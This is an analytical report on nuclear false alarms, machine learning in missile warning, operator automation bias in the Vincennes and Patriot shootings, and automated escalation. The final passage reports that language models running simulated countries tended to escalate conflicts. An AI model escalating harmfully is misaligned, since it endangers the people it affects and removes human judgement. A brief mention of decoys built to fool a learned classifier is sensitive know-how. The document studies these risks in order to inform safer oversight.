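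The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. The boards showed sensor readings alongside the computer's count, so, as Brown told Carter, the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. They still took 32 minutes to resolve it. If the first 200 missiles had been real, some could have started landing before the Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference call.

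The system's design caused part of the delay. NORAD's screens took their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers their equipment was sending to everyone else. Procedure also contributed. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to the second level in order to end the incident. That step automatically set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

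Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. A software patch meant to catch the error failed, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Brown wrote that the episodes had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly at each step. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), were more concerned. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 testimony its officials recalled that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that nobody was about to launch a missile, but a faulty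 chip had led bomber crews to start their engines twice in a week, one of those times when everyone knew that the system was producing errors. NORAD then changed the filler messages, added a display of what it was sending, and built a separate test centre so that engineers would no longer test software on the live system, but GAO found that false events had still not stopped by 1985.

### 1983: sunlight on the clouds

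Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes of warning. In 1983 the Soviet Union added satellites to the warning system to watch American missile fields, hoping to extend the warning to 30 minutes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellites reported one launch, then another, and eventually five in total. Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such reports.

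According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellite looked at the missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, that angle put the satellite in line with a missile base in Montana and the sun, and the clouds probably reflected bright sunlight toward it.

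Petrov judged the alarm false in under five minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes this as largely a guess by an officer who knew that the system had flaws. He thought that an American attack would be massive and that nobody would start a war with five missiles. The website Russia Matters notes that the ground radars also showed no attack.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. An automatic alert had already gone to the General Staff, and several levels of command above the bunker would have examined it. Soviet plans then also relied mainly on retaliating after an attack had landed, so a satellite alarm might have led to a preliminary order but probably not to a launch. Still, Petrov did overrule a computer whose designers had wanted it to make the assessment. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with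 a different view, so that the sun could not blind both at once.

### 1995: a real rocket

Russian warning equipment was working normally on 25 January 1995 when a radar crew detected a fast object over the Barents Sea and watched it separate into sections. It was a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, off the northwest coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. The Nuclear Museum notes that it was close in size to an American Trident submarine missile. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military's European Command. A Trident fired from the Barents Sea could have reached Russia in ten minutes, according to *a close call*, a page by the American documentary programme Frontline.

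The radar operators could not identify the object, and the general on duty passed the alert to Russia's top leaders. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that one reason was the fear that even a single missile might explode high above Russia and disable its electronics. The alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. It ended when radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Norway had sent a notice of the launch on 21 December, but it never reached the radar crews.

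One former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) explains why specialists such as Pavel Podvig think that is an exaggeration. The Russian military maintained that the system had worked as designed and stopped the alarm in time. Outsiders can't check this because Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. A more accurate radar would have tracked the same rocket just as the old one did, so the crew would still have needed the launch notice.

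### The two-sensor rule

In three of these cases, people checked the alarm against a second source, which showed nothing. The American rule that satellites and radars must agree, known as *dual phenomenology*, requires this comparison. Sunlight on a cloud can look like the heat of a rocket engine to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The moon triggered a false radar alarm in Greenland in 1960, but a satellite looking for the heat of a rocket engine would not have detected one.

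Following the rule takes time, because radars detect a missile launched from Russia about ten minutes after satellites do. A missile launched from a submarine may not fly for much longer than that. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, so the full system might work for only a short time.

Checking one source against another also works only if the two are separate. In 1980 the satellites and the submarine-watching radars fed all four command posts directly, while data from the other radars reached three of the posts only through NORAD. The faulty chip was on that shared path. The officers could dismiss its output because they also received data that bypassed it.

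### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. In a million days there would be about one attack and a thousand false alarms, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real.

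If the chance of attack on a given day rose to one in a hundred during a severe crisis, 10,000 such days would bring 100 attacks. The same system would catch 99 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so 91 per cent of its alarms would signal an actual attack.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree greatly raises the chance that a peacetime alarm is real. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, which is as rare as an attack, so a double alarm would be right about half the time. All of that gain disappears if both sensors feed one model, because a single error in the model can then produce both alarms. Even if only one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the chance that a double alarm is real falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

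| What raises the alarm | Chance it is real, peacetime | Chance it is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, one false alarm in ten shared | 1% | 99% |
| Two sensors feeding one model that errs for both | 0.1% | 91% |
| One sensor, false alarms at the 1979–80 rate | 0.01% | 58% |

The last row replaces the invented false-alarm rate with a historical one, based on the four second-level calls in the 547 days from January 1979 to June 1980. The crisis figure then drops to 58 per cent. In the worked game on striking first, a government with slow forces attacked once it was more than 60 per cent sure that the enemy was about to. It would therefore hold back at 58 per cent but strike at 91 per cent, where it would be wrong about one time in eleven.

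The false-alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis, but these figures assume that it stays the same. Both sides would move forces and might hold exercises, giving sensors more to misread, and, as Schelling argued, frightened governments would demand less evidence. If false alarms came one day in a hundred, the 91 per cent would fall to 50. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse had they coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, an unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

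Nobody knows the chance of an attack on a given day. RAND observed that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, let alone an agreed figure. Staff at the consoles still estimate the chance of an attack informally. In 1979 their initial estimate was low because relations were calm. Petrov's was high because 1983 was a tense year, but he dismissed the alarm because the pattern did not fit an attack. That reasoning fails if an enemy really does begin with a few missiles, which is roughly the possibility the Russian general had to consider in 1995.

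### What machine learning changes

Faster detection could give people more time to check a warning. Software could find a launch in satellite data sooner and have the evidence ready when people join the call. It would not shorten the wait for confirmation from radar, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. But if software saved two minutes, a president would have four or five minutes instead of the two or three that NTI estimates.

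Soviet early-warning satellites added perhaps 15 minutes of warning, along with a new source of false alarms. The extra time was valuable if commanders used it to wait for radar data, but launching on the first signal would only have let them act on a false alarm sooner. During a false alarm in June 1980, Strategic Air Command crews started their engines within two minutes, while officers who already doubted the data took half an hour to agree. Faster sensors would not have solved the officers' problem, which was that they couldn't see each other's screens.

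Machine learning could also reduce the number of false alarms. Agahi described software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, and other software that would look for odd sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. In 1980, American satellites already compared what they detected with earlier Soviet launches, but newer methods might do this much better. If they cut false alarms tenfold, to one day in ten thousand, a single alarm in a crisis would be right 99 per cent of the time instead of 91.

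However, developers would have to train on simulated attacks, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns raises the risk of a hidden flaw. This is a bigger problem for recognising attacks than for recognising false alarms. Warning staff have decades of recordings of clouds, reflections and falling rocket parts, and Forden and colleagues described the Russian collection of such data as enviable. Missile tests supply examples of single launches, but nobody has a recording of a mass attack. The alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on simulations would probably have identified it as an attack with great confidence.

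It is also hard to show by testing that a warning system rarely gives false alarms. If a system runs for 3,000 days without one, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 days. Showing that it is below one per 10,000 days would take about 82 years without a false alarm. Testers can replay old recordings much faster than real time, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred. The alignment that set off Petrov's alarm, for example, occurred in the satellites' first year as part of the warning system.

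An enemy or a third party might also feed the system false inputs. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried that a real attack might begin with stray data meant to confuse the staff. A learned model adds another weakness, because an attacker who knows how it classifies objects might build a decoy it would misclassify. If one model processes both satellite and radar data, the attacker has to fool only that model.

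*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also gives the case that such fears are overdone. Armed forces test their systems and have no use for a warning system with serious flaws. Leaders want to keep control of escalation, so they have little reason to hand early warning over to AI entirely. The danger is greatest early on, when users tend to trust a new tool too much. Later they may trust it too little and lose some of the benefit. Daryl Kimball is more pessimistic in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial in Arms Control Today. He expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement, which could cancel out the minutes saved in detection. He also fears automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's answer over one's own.

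On the Soviet side, Podvig (2025) judged that a nuclear force so large and complex was bound to produce accidents and false alarms. Machine learning will not change that, but its effect depends on where it is used. A model that cleans up the data from one sensor lowers that sensor's error rate and keeps the other sensor as an independent check. A model that combines all the data into a single assessment may be more accurate on an ordinary day, but it removes the separate second screen, which exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 by staying blank. A force could get both benefits by running the combined model and showing duty officers each sensor's raw readings beside it, which is roughly how the boards worked in 1980.

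## Does a human operator still act as a check when time is short?

Showing duty officers the raw sensor readings helps only if they check the readings and can act on them. The officers who dismissed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes to do so, and nobody was shooting at them. An air-defence crew may have about one minute and may believe it is the target. Official inquiries have reconstructed two such episodes in detail. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner after forming a belief that their own system's data contradicted. In 2003 American missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted a wrong classification.

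### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

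The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the USS Vincennes's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft takes off, sending a civilian identification code | Labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
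| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet, climbing, civilian code only | One operator reports a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet, climbing | Tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer says it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude begin |
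| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Captain turns the firing key |

The F-14 report came from a device that reads the codes aircraft transmit to identify themselves. When the Airbus took off, the operator selected the plane on the screen and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the device kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never linked a military code to the flight.

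The altitude error is harder to explain, because the sailor who kept announcing that the plane was descending sat at a console that showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new data to fit what they expect. The captain, Will Rogers, relied on an air-warfare officer, who passed on the reports without looking at the console in front of him. The officer testified that he had trusted colleagues known to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not display altitude.

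People outside the ship did not correct the mistake either. The regional naval headquarters agreed to the engagement, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. The headquarters had no live data link, so it knew only what the Vincennes had told it. Another American warship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the plane was no threat, because its course would not bring it close, it was giving off no fighter radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The published inquiry does not list that judgement among the things Rogers weighed.

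The crew also treated the pilot's failure to reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The ship had broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, but the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's system. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact closing at five or six miles a minute and not responding to warnings. It could also have attacked from 13,000 feet.

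If Crowe was right, the human check had failed before anyone misread a number. The crew had to treat the aircraft as hostile until something proved otherwise, and Crowe accepted that a civilian code, a position in an air corridor and a normal altitude were not proof, because an attacker could fake all three. Under that standard, almost no evidence available within four minutes would have stopped the crew from firing.

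The false belief also persisted after the engagement. The Vincennes reported that it had fired at an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. According to Fogarty, that was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recalls that Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a government would be basing its next decision on that inaccurate account.

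Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) objects to judging software this way, because code can meet its specification and still cause an accident if contractors wrote it with little input from its users. Ding argues that such choices, made years before the battle, set the crew up to fail. Crowe's recommendations partly support this, since he wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

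### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In its automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army from the late 1970s, the logic of this mode came from Safeguard, an early anti-missile system for nuclear war. Hawley writes that the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode, but that this changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came away very confident in it.

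On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's explanation of the mistake. Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile. Its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification system had probably lost power without alerting the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted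 identification signal, and it could not see the wider air picture because much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

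Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April the system showed an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

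Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks the interceptor's seeker found the jet by chance while searching for a nonexistent missile. A news report in the AI Incident Database, based on US Central Command's summary, says the battery mistook the jet itself for a missile. In that version, the headquarters above the battery made the same mistake, so the second level of review did not catch the error.

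### Why trusting the machine can look reasonable

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 war. Nine were against enemy missiles and two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The two fatal misclassifications therefore amount to about one in 20,000 flights. A system can be that accurate and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its engagements when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Most peacetime missile warnings are false for the same reason, because real attacks are so rare.

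A crew that knew these figures exactly would put the chance that a missile symbol was real at nine in eleven. With nothing else to go on, the crew should hold fire only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through. Many crews would not think it is, especially if the missile was coming at them. They would approve every shot, so requiring their approval would change nothing.

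So general scepticism is not enough, and an operator can improve on the machine only with information about the particular track, such as a radio call, a flight schedule or another radar's picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of this. It might still have noticed that an alarm for an anti-radiation missile was suspicious, since all nine genuine engagements in that war were against ballistic missiles. But the British inquiry found that training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills that officers needed to follow all the other aircraft had also atrophied during twelve years of focusing on ballistic missiles.

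### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews had little evidence of their own to compare with the machine's, so automation bias only partly explains their behaviour. Experiments can separate automation bias from a lack of evidence by giving participants evidence of their own.

In an experiment quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor systems in a simulated flight task. Some worked alone, while others had a very reliable but imperfect computer that also monitored the systems and recommended what to do. The participants without the computer monitored the systems better. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the computer failed to point out, and errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even when their training and other, completely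 reliable instruments contradicted the computer.

Errors of commission are the more obvious danger for missile warning, because they can turn a false alarm into a launch. Errors of omission could also matter. If staff stop watching a sensor because software monitors it, they are less likely to notice an attack that the software misses or a fault in the sensor.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist and former Pentagon official who wrote that article, ran a much larger experiment with Lauren Kahn, published in 2024. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI, and varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most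 knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

The participants were members of the public, who were in no personal danger if they were wrong. Duty officers have more training and more to lose, which could make them more careful or, if they are frightened, more willing to accept whatever answer is on the screen. The pattern still suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than none if it teaches operators what a system can do without showing them how it fails.

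### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz uses the experiment to support a model of how trust in a technology changes over time. In an early period of *overconfidence*, people think the technology works better than it does. The model predicts that operators will then show automation bias, and that governments will take more risks in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance. In a later *trust gap*, often after accidents, the technology has improved but people's opinion of it has not, so staff may ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, in which Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. As people gain experience, they reach *calibration*, when their trust roughly matches the technology's performance and both kinds of error become less common.

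Patriot went through the first two of these, but not when the model implies. The system had been in service for almost twenty years by 2003, so novelty doesn't explain the overconfidence, which grew after Patriot appeared to succeed in combat in 1991. Operational tests had already exposed the misclassification problem, but Hawley found that the information never reached operator training, so long experience did not teach operators how far to trust the system. After the F/A-18 shooting, overconfidence gave way to distrust, and the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

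Nuclear warning staff may have even less chance to learn how much to trust their systems. They see many false alarms but no real attacks, so they can learn how often the system is wrong when it sounds an alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack. Software updates could also change the error rate before anyone had learned the old one. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap may be useful here as a hedge against automation bias. It would slow the response somewhat, but that matters little for a state that does not need to launch quickly.

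### When the person is the weaker part

Tired, angry and undertrained people make mistakes that cost lives, and Horowitz argues that software might reduce them. On the Vincennes, for example, the sensors tracked the airliner correctly throughout, but the crew got its altitude wrong, attached the wrong code to it and passed both errors to the captain.

Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had acted alone. Crowe pointed out that it could not identify the type of an aircraft and that nobody had ever claimed it could. It had the plane's altitude and civilian code, but somebody would still have had to write a rule for an unidentified aircraft that approaches during a battle and does not answer. A rule based on Crowe's standard of proof could also have led Aegis to fire. The accurate data would have helped most if the software had alerted the captain that the plane was climbing and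 left him to reconsider.

The case for automation is stronger against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003, with eight clear successes, one probable success, and no damage or casualties among coalition forces. These missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, and the record includes no comparison with crews working by hand. But Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, thinks such engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to take part in directly. Requiring human approval of each step would in practice mean not intercepting the missile.

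Automation suited the nine missile engagements, but the Defense Science Board still wanted operators to have more control, because most of what a Patriot battery detects is not a ballistic missile. Automation was a poor match for the 41,000 flights around those engagements.

### What makes approval a real check

Hawley complains that American policy has for decades required "positive human control" of such systems without defining it, and that officials often treat the requirement as met if somebody is sitting at the console. The same objection applies to newer official pledges of human control. Judging by the record, four things seem to determine whether the person's approval can change the outcome.

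A human operator can act as a check only if there is time for a step that could change the decision. On the Vincennes, that step was looking at a console, which takes a second or two, so a longer deadline might not have helped unless somebody used it to look. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to wait for the aircraft's path to change. A president deciding whether to launch on warning needs radar confirmation, and if the deadline falls before it arrives, extra seconds of thought add little.

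The person also needs independent information. In 1980 the duty officers could see sensor readings that bypassed the faulty chip. The headquarters that approved the Vincennes's request had only the ship's own description. On board, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Fogarty could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion separately. A reviewer who has already heard "F-14" on the voice circuit is less independent than one who sees only the track. This is one reason to give the check to someone other than the crew under threat, as the better judgement on the Sides suggests. It works only if that second crew or headquarters has the data and a way to object.

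Whether operators use their authority to refuse depends on what happens to those who do. Patriot operators could formally decline to fire, but they were trained to trust the system, and a mistaken refusal might have killed them. After the F/A-18 shooting, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the officer had acted as the Army trained its crews to act. The Army has since taught operators to question the system's classifications, though in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short. He also doubts that anyone can stay alert enough for the job, which Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

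The default determines what happens if the operator freezes, misunderstands or runs out of time. In 2003, keeping Patriot launchers on standby made the default cautious. One ambiguous order removed that protection because the software treated "ready" as permission to fire. A safer design would have required a separate command to shoot. The Air Force's later rule made not firing the default in every case. Hawley considered that impractical against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived during that war, so the rule was never tested against them.

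Holding fire is a safe default only for a side that can survive being wrong, and a battery under missile attack often cannot. A nuclear state with submarines at sea could still retaliate if it held fire by mistake, so its officers have room to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did. A state that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to make launching the default, and an officer there who is asked to approve a launch is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

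## Can automated forces escalate a conflict that nobody chose?

Automated forces could plausibly turn an incident into a battle before any commander had chosen to fight, especially in cyber operations and at short range. When Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, nobody shot back. If they had fired on an enemy whose defences were also automatic, the two sides could have exchanged fire within seconds. Analysts call a war that grows in this way a flash war. Nobody has recorded one, so the evidence comes from a stock-market crash, a few wargames and simulated crises played by AI models. Software alone is much less likely to take a conflict to nuclear war. The more plausible nuclear danger is that leaders see their radars and command networks failing and cannot tell why.

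### Two fast systems and a false alarm

The best-known statement of the argument is *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a *Foreign Policy* article by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security. Scharre argues that armed forces gain by automating more of the fighting because machines react faster than people, but that accidents then also unfold at machine speed. He compares the danger to the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. Regulators limit those crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

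*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how this could happen. In a severe political crisis, two states deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. The control software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or by hitting back before it loses its drones. It could mistake sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction for an attack, and fire. The second swarm then faces a real attack and responds to it. In RAND's terms, the first shot is accidental and the rest are inadvertent, because the software is then doing what its owners intended.

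Neither side can test this in advance. A navy can run its own software against a simulated enemy, but it does not have the enemy's real software, which may have changed since the last intelligence report. Altmann and Sauer add that this kind of spiral requires fast autonomous weapons on both sides.

An everyday example of automated escalation is a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. Two sellers used pricing software. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At one round a day, a $40 book would pass $20 million in eight weeks. This is the unstable case in Schelling's model, where the product of the two sides' reactions is greater than one. Neither seller knew the other's rule, but they had weeks to notice the problem, and one of them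 eventually did.

A state might accept the risk because it expects its rivals to. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for actions that must happen faster than humans can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate. CNAS (2021) warned that giving in to this competitive pressure could make people lose control over escalation and make wars harder to end. Some American writers call combat at machine speed "hyperwar", and some Chinese writers call it a battlefield "singularity".

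### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when an American fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program's rule was to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the futures trade publication FOW, reports the official findings. Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, the combined selling drove the futures down about 3 per cent. The fast traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000, about 49 per cent of the market's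 volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

Those figures imply that about 55,000 contracts changed hands. The 9 per cent rule allows nearly 5,000 more sales on that turnover, although the fast traders had absorbed only 200 contracts. The rule therefore made the fund's program sell faster as the crash got worse.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, which gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The price stopped falling and soon recovered. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a cent in the following minutes. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators then required a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to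 prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee that reviewed the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if big news caused the next crash.

### Why speed makes a run more likely

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model the general problem in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. Each investor must either run, by selling or withdrawing money, or stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs *c* and pays back *b* only if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1. Each investor has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of that resilience.

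In the model, an investor at the tipping point cannot tell how many others will run and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If the resilience is 0.6, there is a 60 per cent chance that few enough will run for the system to survive. Staying is therefore worthwhile only when *b* times the resilience exceeds *c*, so the system collapses if its resilience is below *c*/*b*. The same kind of reasoning made a threshold below 0.5 dangerous in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model of war.

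Now suppose that people who try to run often fail because they are slow, while AI traders always succeed. If *p* is the chance that a person succeeds and *μ* is the fraction of investors that are AI, the tipping point becomes:

tipping point = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.4. With only human investors, the system collapses if its resilience is below 0.20. That threshold rises to 0.35 if half the investors are AI and to 0.50 if all are. A system with a resilience of 0.30 therefore survives if all its investors are human but collapses if all are AI, even though nobody's aims or information have changed. Adding fast AI investors also makes the slower human ones more likely to run, because the AI investors' withdrawals hurt anyone who stays.

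Danielsson and Uthemann describe two other effects of AI. More accurate information makes investors' behaviour more uniform, so that either almost nobody runs or almost everybody does. Shared data and similar software also make investors act together. A single fleet could have this second problem. Ten ships with the same classification software might all make the same mistake about a doubtful radar track, whereas ten captains judging it themselves probably would not.

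War differs from a stock market crash in several ways. An investor who sells is out of danger, whereas a ship that fires gives the enemy a reason to fire back. A sinking cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades. Falling share prices also attract bargain hunters, who limit a crash, while a weakened enemy may attract further attacks.

The most important difference is that markets have an authority above the traders. In 2010 the exchange could stop everyone at once without asking them. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority to enforce shared rules. A government that ordered its own forces to pause would leave them holding fire while the enemy continued, so both sides would have to arrange a pause beforehand.

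### What happened in RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

The players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This resembles a tactic from Schelling's work on bargaining, in which a side makes a threat more believable by giving up some control over whether it carries the threat out. Setting a fleet to automatic shows the enemy that nobody will have time to reconsider, but this is frightening only because it raises the chance of a shot that nobody ordered.

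RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate, making a crisis harder to calm. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the study, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One side reduces its operations to show restraint or make room for talks, and the other side's software, programmed to exploit every tactical opening, attacks harder.

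RAND called the study exploratory, and it rests on a single game. In any such game, someone has to decide how the imaginary machines behave. The result makes unintended escalation by automated forces more believable, because experienced people produced it while pursuing other goals, but it cannot show how often real systems would escalate this way.

### Simulated crises between language models

Since 2024 researchers have also replaced the human players with large language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had models run imaginary countries that could do anything from building trade links to launching nuclear weapons. Every country in a given game used the same model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, according to Discover's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*. Several of these models, all now long out of date, tended to escalate.

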